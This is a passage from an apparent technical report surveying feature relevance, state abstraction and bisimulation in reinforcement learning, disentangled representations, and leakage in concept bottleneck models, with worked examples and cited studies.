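| Neither switch | 1/2 |
| The first switch only | 1/2 |
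| The second switch only | 1/2 |
| Both switches | 0 or 1 |

Neither switch predicts the outcome alone, so a method that scores features one at a time would discard both, even though together they determine it. Under Kohavi and John's definition, both are strongly relevant, because removing either one reduces a certain prediction to a 50/50 guess.

Kohavi and John's own example adds three more features. X₃ has nothing to do with the lamp, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. X₁ is still strongly relevant. X₂ and X₄ are now only weakly relevant, since either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Kohavi and John tried four definitions from earlier work on this example. Every feature was relevant under one definition, none under another, and only X₁ under the other two, although X₁ alone predicts nothing.

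With weakly relevant features, there may be no single list of what matters. {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} predict the lamp equally well, and neither is better under the definitions, though a reader may well prefer one. The child-welfare screeners who struggled with "role of child is sibling is FALSE" would presumably have found the same fact easier to read without the negation.

### Filters and wrappers

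A filter, one of the two main ways to select features automatically, chooses them from the data before learning starts, without regard to which learning program will use them. One filter, FOCUS, looks for the smallest set of features that determines the label of every training case. If medical records include each patient's social security number, FOCUS will choose that number alone because it identifies every patient in the sample, even though it doesn't help with new patients. Another filter, Relief, compares a case with its nearest neighbour of the same class and its nearest neighbour of the other class, and gives more weight to features that differ only in the second comparison. Relief tends to keep two relevant features even when one makes the other redundant.

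A wrapper runs the learning program itself on different subsets of the features, estimates the accuracy of each resulting model on held-out cases, and keeps the best subset. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, usually too many to try. Kohavi and John's simplest wrapper therefore starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the estimated accuracy, stopping when no single addition improves it.

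They tested it on problems that included Corral, an artificial dataset where the label is (A₀ and A₁) or (B₀ and B₁). Corral also has a random feature and one that matches the label 75% of the time. Filters will generally select this last feature. A wrapper could in principle discover that it does harm, but the simple wrapper chose it first and then stopped, because adding any other single feature didn't improve the estimated accuracy. The accuracy of ID3, another decision-tree learner, fell from 100% with all the features to 75% with only the one the wrapper chose. As in the staircase lamp example, a greedy search won't add one feature of a pair that only helps when both are present.

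On eight real datasets, the same wrapper raised ID3's average accuracy from 84.5% to 86.7%. On six artificial datasets, five of which involve interactions between several features, it lowered the average from 86.1% to 76.5%. Kohavi and John got much better results with best-first search, which can return to earlier candidates instead of stopping at the first dead end.

### Relevant features that do not help

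Kohavi and John show that the best subset of features for a learner can omit relevant features and include irrelevant ones.

Suppose the label is (X₁ and X₂) or X₃, with all eight combinations of feature values equally likely. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the learner can only express rules that join conditions with "and", its best rule is X₃ alone, which is wrong only when X₁ and X₂ are true and X₃ is false, so it is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other features to the rule makes it less accurate. Hiding strongly relevant features also helped the learning program ID3, raising its accuracy on one artificial dataset from 90.3% to 97.2%.

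An irrelevant feature can still be useful. A feature that always equals 1 carries no information, so it is irrelevant by any definition. Yet a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and checks whether the total exceeds zero may need it, because the weight on a constant feature is its only way of shifting the threshold. Kohavi and John think such cases are rare and that one should generally remove irrelevant features.

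So relevance depends on the task, while usefulness also depends on the learner. Someone who learns that a classifier uses only X₃ would be wrong to conclude that X₁ and X₂ don't matter to the task.

### From features to states

An agent that acts over time usually learns from rewards rather than correct labels, and those rewards may depend on actions taken many steps earlier. For such an agent, the natural question is which states it can treat as the same.

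A state abstraction is a map φ: S → S̄ that assigns each state to one of a smaller set of abstract states. Dropping a feature gives one such map, which merges all states that differ only in that feature. Other maps merge states in ways that dropping features cannot.

In a simple example, an agent moves around a four by four grid, with coordinates (x, y) from (1, 1) at the bottom left to (4, 4) at the top right. It can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right cell, where the task ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A light beside the grid shows red, green or blue at random at each step. With 16 cells and 3 colours, there are 48 states. The map φ(x, y, colour) = (x, y) drops the colour and leaves 16 states.

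The standard test of whether this is safe is bisimulation, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces to work by Dean, Givan and colleagues from 1997 onward. Two states s and s′ may share an abstract state only if, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a)

and, for every abstract state C,

Σ_{u∈C} T(s, a, u) = Σ_{u∈C} T(s′, a, u).

The first condition requires equal rewards. The second requires an equal chance of reaching each abstract state, regardless of which detailed state within it the agent ends up in. For example, moving right from cell (3, 2) earns nothing and leads to cell (4, 2), whether the light is red or blue. Colour doesn't affect the reward or the next cell for any other cell and action either, so the abstraction can ignore it. This shrinks a table with one value for each state and action from 192 entries to 64.

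### What different abstractions preserve

Bisimulation is a strict criterion, and a weaker one is often enough for an agent. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) puts five kinds of abstraction into one framework. The same researchers restate the results in a short later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

Most of the five refer to Q-values. Q^π(s, a) is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the same quantity when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. In the table, "planning" means computing the best policy for the abstract model and using it in the original task. Q-learning estimates optimal Q-values from experience. The second column gives the smallest number of abstract states that each kind of abstraction allows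 for the coloured grid, counting the finished state separately.

| What merged states must share | Abstract states in the grid | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | 16 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | 16 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal Q-values | 15 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
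| Best action and its value | 10 | Optimal | May not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal |
| Best action only | 3 | May be suboptimal | May settle on a suboptimal policy |

Cells (2, 3) and (3, 2) are both three moves from the goal, and each of the four moves has the same value in both cells. An abstraction that preserves only optimal Q-values can therefore merge them, leaving 15 states. If only the best action and its value have to match, cells at the same distance from the goal can merge when they share a best move, leaving 10 states. If only the best action has to match, three states are enough: go up, go right, and finished.

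The last kind of abstraction can fail because it may merge a good state with a bad one. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a button at each end. The left button gives a reward of 0.1 and the right one gives 1, and stepping left also gives 0.05. At either end the best action is to press the button, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge the two ends. From the middle, both directions now seem to lead to the same state, so the agent steps left for the extra 0.05. With γ = 0.9 it receives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14 instead of the 0.9 it would get by going right. An abstraction that also preserves the value of the best action would keep the ends separate. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may still work with the coarser abstraction.

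They also give an example in which the relevance of a colour depends on what the abstraction preserves. Their grid has four features: x, y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, or it can raise the colour or the counter by one, though it never benefits from doing either. The penalty for raising the counter is constant, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. An abstraction that preserves optimal Q-values keeps x, y and the colour, because the colour affects the value of a bad action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just x and y. One that preserves only the best action keeps just x, and planning with x alone gives a suboptimal policy. A claim that a feature is relevant to a task must therefore specify whether it is relevant to predicting what will happen, comparing all the actions, or choosing the best one.

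The coarser abstractions are also hard to find. An agent generally has to solve a task to know which states share a best action, and by then it has little need for the abstraction. Jong and Stone, who studied when an agent can ignore a feature without changing its policy, observed that discovering structure is harder than learning policies. They proposed discovering abstractions in easy tasks and reusing them in hard ones. Walsh and colleagues take the same approach with an algorithm that solves several small tasks, finds the features that matter in any of them, and keeps those features for a new task.

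### The cost of approximate abstraction

Exact matches may be rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random tasks with 100 states and could not merge any of them, since no two had the same optimal Q-values. They therefore allowed states to merge when their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The abstract model takes a weighted average of the merged states' rewards and transitions. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every state s,

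V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s, and V^φ(s) is the value of following the abstract model's best policy from s in the original task.

1. Averaging introduces an error of at most ε at each step of looking ahead. With discounting, these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in any Q-value.
2. The agent may overrate the action it picks by this much and underrate the best action by as much, so one choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
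3. The agent may make such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ once more.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. An agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10 at this discount, so one that could have earned 10 still gets at least 8. With ε = 0.05 the bound rises to 10, which is useless because no policy could lose more than that. In general, the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, merged states must therefore differ by less than 0.005.

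Abel and colleagues also bound the loss when merged states have rewards and transition probabilities within ε of each other, a looser form of bisimulation. This criterion has the advantage that one can check it without solving the task, but the guarantee is far weaker:

V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. For a task with 48 states, and the same γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 866, when the most an agent can earn is still 10.

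Actual losses can be much smaller than these worst cases. In the experiments, where γ was 0.95, behaviour on a ten-state chain stayed optimal as ε grew and the number of abstract states fell. In a task where a taxi takes a passenger to a destination, the policy kept its full value up to an ε of about 0.025, then lost value sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that the agent receives no reward once a merge hides something it needs to reach the goal. They built all these abstractions by solving the tasks first, so the experiments show how much compression is possible but not how an agent would find it.

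When data are scarce, merging states may be worthwhile even if it makes the representation of the task less accurate, because having fewer states leaves more data for estimating each one. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) uses statistical tests to choose between finer and coarser abstractions. Kohavi and John's distinction between relevance and usefulness therefore applies to acting as well as to predicting.

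### What a reader could learn from an abstract model

All these results start from an MDP that someone has already specified, including what counts as success and what the actions do. They mainly help answer the first of the five questions, what matters. The abstraction may or may not preserve the answers to the other four.

Under bisimulation, the 16-state grid keeps the true rewards and effects of every move. A reader who knew which cell each abstract state stood for could see from the model what counts as success and what actions do, and could work out how to choose. The 15-state version loses some of this. If the merged cells (2, 3) and (3, 2) have equal weight, moving up in the abstract model leads to (2, 4) half the time and to (3, 3) the other half, although the move has only one possible result from either cell. An agent that plans with this model still acts optimally, but a reader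 would be misled about what "up" does. A reader of the three-state version would learn little beyond how to choose.

The value-loss bound partly answers the last question, why and within what limits, by giving the most value an agent can lose by using the abstraction. But it assumes that the rewards and transitions stay as specified. If someone later used the light to signal that a cell was blocked, the colour would matter, and the 16-state model would not show this.

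### Learning an abstraction from observations

The bisimulation test requires a list of states and their transition probabilities. A robot with a camera has neither, so researchers train a neural network, the encoder, to turn each observation into a vector that should serve as φ. Many replace the yes-or-no test with a distance that is small when two observations lead to similar rewards and similar futures. They train the encoder so that the distances between its vectors match this distance.

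*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods with two simpler ones on 370 combinations of simulated robot-control task and distraction. As in the coloured grid, part of each state matters, and the rest changes independently of the agent and never affects the reward. The distractions included random numbers added to the robot's readings and videos playing in the background.

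Earlier studies had mostly reported only how much reward the agents earned. Luo and colleagues also measured how well the encoder ignored the distraction. Let P be the average distance between the vectors for two observations that share the relevant state but differ in the distraction, and N the average distance for two observations picked at random. Their denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P).

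The measure equals 1 if the distraction does not affect the vector, and 0 if changing only the distraction moves the vector as far, on average, as picking another observation at random.

The exact bisimulation distance would guarantee perfect filtering, but it is hard to compute, and the five methods' approximations do not in general have this guarantee. An encoder trained on the distances alone filtered out some of the distraction, but less than one trained to predict its own next vector. DeepMDP, one of the simpler methods, predicts rewards and its own next vector without using distances. On a hard task that involves turning an object with a finger, it scored 168 out of 1,000, and 926 after the researchers added layer normalisation, a routine rescaling of the network's activity. The best distance-based method on that task scored 885 without layer normalisation and 917 with it. So some of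 the success that earlier papers credited to bisimulation distances probably came from other parts of the training.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) notes that training models to reconstruct their observations creates an incentive to retain distractions too. Its method removes that incentive and adds bisimulation. The paper reports strong results on image tasks with heavy distractions, and says the learned vectors keep relevant features and discard irrelevant variation.

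### Guarantees that do not depend on a reader

None of these guarantees requires the abstraction to be understandable to a person. If someone replaced the 16 cell coordinates with random serial numbers, the map would still be a bisimulation and every proof would still hold, but nobody could tell from an abstract state where the agent was. Likewise, a high denoising factor shows that a vector no longer contains the distraction, but not that anyone can interpret what remains.

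Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that work on state abstraction has aimed to reduce the data that non-interpretable models need. They use the same mathematics but restrict φ, so that the abstract state consists only of answers to k yes-or-no questions, chosen from a bank that people or a language model wrote in advance. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the bank has 12 questions about whether quantities such as the pole's angle or speed exceed a threshold. The method looks for questions that separate states with different Q-values. If the Q-values of two states that share all their answers never differ by more than ε, Abel and colleagues' bound applies unchanged.

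With a quarter of the questions in the bank and perfectly accurate answers, the method earned more reward than three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks. It beat the best of them by 159% on the pole task and by 5% on a boxing game, but did poorly on Pong. For a standard dataset of bird photographs, researchers usually use 112 attributes hand-picked from 312. The method chose the same 112, as did a much simpler method that ranks attributes by how much they vary.

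The wording of the questions makes these abstract states readable, but the bound does not take it into account. Raman and colleagues use the number of questions, k, as a proxy for readability and keep it small because a longer list can be harder to follow. Their main experiments measure reward, the effect of correcting wrong answers, and agreement with hand-picked lists, but not whether people can use the chosen questions to predict what the agent will do.

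## Features learned by neural networks, and attempts to make them readable

A neural network that learns from raw inputs forms its own features. These features have no names, even when they suit the task well, unlike the questions written in words that Raman and colleagues used. Researchers have tried to work out what such features mean, and also to train networks whose features have a clear meaning from the start.

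### Simple features that stayed hard to interpret

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and the same pattern of marriages and children. Given a person and one of twelve relations, such as "aunt", the network had to find the relative. It first had to represent each person using only six units. After training, one unit mainly separated the English people from the Italians, a second tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Hinton hadn't supplied these features, but he could recognise them because he knew the trees.

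Derthick (1991), in *A Minimal Encoding Approach to Feature Discovery*, wanted to discover such features automatically and use them in Cyc, a large hand-written knowledge base of common-sense facts. People would have to understand whatever he added, which he considered beyond the neural networks of the time. He therefore made simplicity part of the score for candidate features. In minimal encoding generally, the best features are those that minimise

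length of the features' definitions + length of the data when described with those features.

A feature such as "generation" is worth having if it shortens the list of family facts by more than the length of its definition.

This gave cleaner and more intuitive features on Hinton's data. But when Derthick didn't know the solution in advance, even features that met the simplicity criteria were hard to interpret. This made him doubt the usefulness of any algorithm that invents radically new basic terms for a knowledge base, at least without much better tools for explaining them.

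This is one researcher's judgement rather than a test with readers, but it is early evidence against a premise that Konidaris's argument needs but doesn't state, that a compact representation is also readable. It also shows a weakness of testing on familiar data. Someone who already has the concept of a generation only needs to check that a feature matches it. With unfamiliar data, they would have to form the concept from a list of cases.

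### The case against designing representations

Brooks and Sutton each argued, on different evidence, against having designers go back to supplying features themselves, which is one option if people struggle to read the features that machines find.

Brooks, who objected to hand-made abstractions, thought that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence. A robot can look at the room instead of consulting a description of it. His evidence was a series of mobile robots. In one, the bottom layer of control used sonar readings to steer the robot away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and no part of the robot held a map or a list of objects. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that can perceive and move about than to get from those animals to human reasoning, which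 Brooks took as a sign that perceiving and moving are the hard part.

Brooks's robots show that an agent can avoid obstacles and explore without a central description of its task. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on things the robot can't currently sense, such as bringing an orange to a user in another room. People also designed the robots' layers, instead of having the robots learn them, and could say what each layer was for.

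Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, objected to building in human knowledge at all. He describes a recurring pattern. Researchers put their own understanding of a problem into a program, and the program improves for a while and then stops improving. Eventually a general method that relies on search or learning overtakes it, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He gives four cases:

- In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
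- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, first in a competition in the 1970s and then across the field.
- In vision, networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

Sutton selected these histories, and he doesn't count the cases in which built-in knowledge continued to help. He also acknowledges that vision networks keep some built-in design, including convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. Still, the four fields are important and the pattern in them is clear. Success in all four means playing or recognising better, which didn't require anyone to read what the system had learned. Sutton's argument is also only about what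 designers put in, so it gives no reason not to try to read features after a machine has found them.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the belief that accurate models have to be opaque. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions:

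1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else the prediction is no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

fraction of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

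With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS can eliminate most of them mathematically, and it found the best one in under a minute.

A judge can also see what this list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A second model that imitates COMPAS wouldn't necessarily show them which factors COMPAS uses. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation could predict the scores well by using race even if COMPAS never does.

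Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it might be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that simple rules can match a deep network. Her evidence about learned models is more relevant. She reports that interpretable and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting re-arrest, under many definitions of it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readability improved accuracy in that project, because the team gained more by reading the results, correcting the data and building better features. Its most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

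Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and prior arrests, which people have already chosen to record. Two of Sutton's cases, speech and vision, start from sound waves and pixels, for which nobody has chosen such features in advance. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but people would still have to define the meaningful features, or the model would have to learn them.

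### Disentanglement and the β-VAE

Some researchers hoped that a network could find interpretable features without labels. Suppose every picture in a collection shows a square, and the pictures differ only in the square's position and size. A representation of these pictures is disentangled if one of its numbers changes only with position and another only with size. A person could then change one number, look at the resulting picture and name the feature that number represents.

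Most methods for this build on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution Q(z|x) over short lists of numbers z, which researchers call codes. A decoder then tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that distribution. The β-VAE trains both to maximise

E[log P(x|z)] − β · KL(Q(z|x) ‖ P(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution is from a fixed reference distribution P(z), usually one in which the numbers are independent standard normal variables. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β penalizes information in the code more heavily.

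For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the divergence is zero, but the number carries no information. If it gives μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for a particular image, the divergence is about 3.8, and at β = 4 the penalty is about 15. The network should therefore use a number only if it helps reconstruction a lot. Researchers hoped this pressure would make each number represent a separate factor.

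### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this can't work in general. The argument is easiest to see with two normal variables. Let z₁ be the square's position and z₂ its size, measured so that each is an independent standard normal variable. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

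u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0. Since they come from rotating independent normal variables, zero covariance means they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables, with the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂.

| Square | Position and size (z₁, z₂) | Rotated code (u₁, u₂) |
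|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Moved right | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Enlarged | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Moved right and enlarged | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

A decoder can undo the rotation before drawing the square, so both codes produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the pictures therefore cannot identify which pair of variables is the real one. If it finds u₁ and u₂, moving the square changes both numbers, and a person would find no single number that means "position".

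The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged, while almost everywhere each output of f depends on every input:

∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

It therefore also covers uniform distributions, which a simple rotation would change. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data would not help. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) keeps the restriction to independent factors, but says that a similar result is expected to hold for dependent ones.

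The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible source of data. Real images have structure, and a method may have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that favours position and size. Locatello and colleagues say this explicitly, and ran a large experiment to test whether existing methods had such a bias.

They tested six methods, each at six penalty strengths and with 50 random starting points per strength, on seven sets of images whose true factors were known. This produced 12,600 models. They measured disentanglement in six ways. One measure, the mutual information gap, finds the two numbers in the code that carry the most information about a factor and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger. The gap is large when only one number carries the factor.

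The random starting point and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no way to identify them without knowing the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on other images. Most methods also only partly succeeded in making a code's numbers uncorrelated. The numbers were uncorrelated in codes drawn at random from Q(z|x), but remained correlated in the average code, which people generally use as the representation. The study also did not find that disentangled representations let a later program learn from fewer examples.

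These images were simple, with a handful of factors each, so the result is quite discouraging for harder images. As in Derthick's experience, people could identify good features when they already knew the answer.

Even a perfectly disentangled code would not show which factors matter for a task, so a person would still have to name the factors and then choose among them. Supporters wanted such codes to be independent of any task, so a code for the kitchen would include the colour of the tablecloth as well as the position of the orange. *What the hell is representation?* (Nemati, 2013) argued that a representation is good only for a set of objectives and under given constraints.

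### Concept bottleneck models

The alternative is for people to supply the names. A concept is a feature with a human name, such as "wing colour". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model as a network trained on triples (x, c, y), where x is the input, c the concepts that someone has recorded for it, and y the label. The network has two parts,

ĉ = h(x) and ŷ = g(ĉ),

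so the predicted label depends on the image only through the predicted concepts. The idea is older, but Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave it this name in 2020 and compared three ways to train the two parts.

| Training | How h learns | How g learns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | From images and recorded concepts | From recorded concepts and labels |
| Sequential | From images and recorded concepts | From h's predicted concepts and labels |
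| Joint | Together with g | Together with h |

Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so λ sets the trade-off between concept accuracy and label accuracy.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The models had to name the species of each bird and grade the severity of arthritis in each knee. The jointly trained model misnamed about one in five birds, the other two variants about one in four, and an ordinary network a little over one in six. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network, with a typical error of about 0.42 of a grade for the best of them and 0.44 for the ordinary network.

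People can also correct these models. A radiologist who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can change that concept's score, and g will recalculate the grade. In the knee experiment, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The experiment simulated these corrections using concept values already on record, so it shows what accurate corrections could achieve but doesn't test how well doctors would make them.

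Naming the concepts takes work because someone has to label them in the training images. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues replaced noisy labels on individual photographs with the majority label for each species. A bird's wings could then be labelled black even in a photograph where they were hidden.

### How concept scores can hide information

A concept's score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Suppose a model has one concept, "red breast", and has to distinguish two equally common species that both have red breasts. Species A has a hooked beak and species B has a straight one, but beak shape isn't among the concepts. If the score reflects only whether the breast is red, the model can do no better than chance.

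A jointly trained model can do better through what researchers call leakage. It can give a red-breast score of 0.90 to birds with hooked beaks and 0.99 to birds with straight ones. A person reading either score would correctly conclude that the breast is red, but g can learn to output A for scores below 0.95 and B for scores above it, and so be right every time.

This trick can lower the standard training loss. The penalty for a correct "yes" with score p is −ln p, so scores of 0.90 and 0.99 give an average concept loss of ½(0.105 + 0.010) ≈ 0.058. The label loss can fall from ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to nearly zero. The total loss therefore falls whenever λ is below about 12. Raising λ further wouldn't necessarily prevent the trick, since scores of 0.990 and 0.999 would encode the same information with a tenth of the concept loss.

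Leakage makes the displayed reason wrong, since the model identified the species from the beak but the explanation lists only the breast. It can also make an accurate correction harmful. If a person is certain that a bird of species A has a red breast, they may change its red-breast score from 0.90 to 1. This moves the score above 0.95, so the model wrongly predicts species B.

Independent training avoids this particular problem because g learns only from recorded yes-or-no values, which don't contain the small differences between scores. This may partly explain why independent training did worse than joint training on the bird task.

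*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti, Harbron and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to measure the problem. One measure covers the unintended information that concepts carry about the label, and the other covers what they carry about each other. In the bird example, the red-breast score reveals one bit about the species beyond what the recorded concept provides. A test of concept accuracy would miss this because the model correctly identifies every breast as red.

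### Attempts to stop leakage, and a defence of it

Rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches g would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. Researchers call this a hard concept bottleneck. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that yes-or-no concepts reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. With many concepts, a network could still pass on extra information through the pattern of its mistakes.

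Concept embedding models go in the opposite direction, giving each concept a whole vector instead of a single score to recover the accuracy that a narrow bottleneck loses. A vector has more room for hidden information, and Parisini and colleagues found that these models leak information about the label by design and also leak information between concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also says that they may be less interpretable than the original kind. It attributes the general problem to the training objective, which lets a score contain other information as long as it predicts its concept well. The paper therefore adds a penalty, based on the information bottleneck method, for anything in the score beyond its concept.

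Such a penalty can't supply a missing concept. If the recorded concepts don't determine the label, as with the two red-breasted species, a model with no leakage has to be less accurate than one that leaks. Adding "beak shape" to the list would solve the problem, but someone would first have to notice that it is missing.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be acceptable when the list of concepts is incomplete. One of its test models has 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Experts can still correct the named concepts if training has prepared the model for corrections. The paper also objects that critics rarely say which definition of interpretability makes a leaky model worse, so their claim can't be tested.

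The objection is fair, but under this report's definition, whether a representation is interpretable depends on the reader's purpose. A leaky model may be good enough for someone who wants to correct its concepts. But if 500 unnamed numbers also affect the result, the model is worse for someone who wants to predict its answers from the named concepts, or to check that those answers depend on nothing else. The dispute continues, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) studies both harmless leakage and the damage that correcting only some concepts can do.

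### Why the strongest features can mislead

People who examine an ordinary network, which has no named concepts, often begin with the most prominent patterns in its activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that prominence can be a poor guide to what the network computes.

In their simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

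(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

This extends the staircase lamp to four inputs, where knowing any three doesn't help at all. The remaining inputs were noise. By the end of training, the network's outputs matched both features perfectly on new data. Each feature mattered to exactly one output, so neither was more useful than the other.

The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

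R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activity from the feature) / (total variance of the activity).

The easy feature explained far more. A plot of the two directions in which the activity varied most showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone looking at this plot might conclude that the network had learned nothing else.

A network can work well even when one feature explains much more of its activity than another. For example, one unit might take the values +3 and −3 for an easy feature, and a second unit +1 and −1 for a hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the activity and the hard one 10%. The output layer only needs to check the sign of each unit, and it can do this equally well for both.

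Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's share of the activity kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Hard features can also take more forms inside a network, because the network can compute them from intermediate steps in several ways. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the relevant inputs.

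They found similar biases in several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers also tended to represent a feature more strongly if they had to report it earlier in their output. Some combinations of network, training method and task weakened or reversed the bias. The researchers knew both features because they had defined them. In a network whose features nobody knows in advance, a faint pattern of activity may matter as much to the output as a strong one. This includes networks that people examine with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into simpler patterns.

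## Choosing the relevant features: people's plans and language models

People constantly decide which features of a task matter. Someone crossing a street watches the next car's speed and distance and ignores its colour, but the colour matters if the same person wants a taxi. Psychologists and neuroscientists have built mathematical models of this ability, and roboticists have used language models to make similar choices for machines. Both groups mostly work with objects and properties that already have names, so they don't have to work out what a network's learned features mean.

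### Attention and memory

An agent can fail by ignoring too much as well as too little. Suppose getting home is worth 10 and being hit by a car is worth −100. Someone who treats every moment on the pavement as the same situation might find that stepping into the road gets them home 60% of the time and gets them hit 40% of the time. They would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 from crossing, so their best policy is to wait forever. If they split the situation into "car approaching" and "no car", they can wait in the first, cross in the second and get home safely.

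According to one account in neuroscience, people learn useful task representations through selective attention, which removes features that don't affect the outcome, and memory, which adds relevant facts they can't currently see, such as which side of the road people drive on in a particular country.

Experimenters studied attention by asking people to choose repeatedly among three pictures that differed in shape, colour and texture. Only one of these mattered at a time. If it was shape, one shape might pay off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The participants knew the rules, but not which feature mattered. Their choices fitted a model in which they learn a value v for every shape, colour and texture, and attention controls how much each value changes:

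new v = old v + η · δ · w

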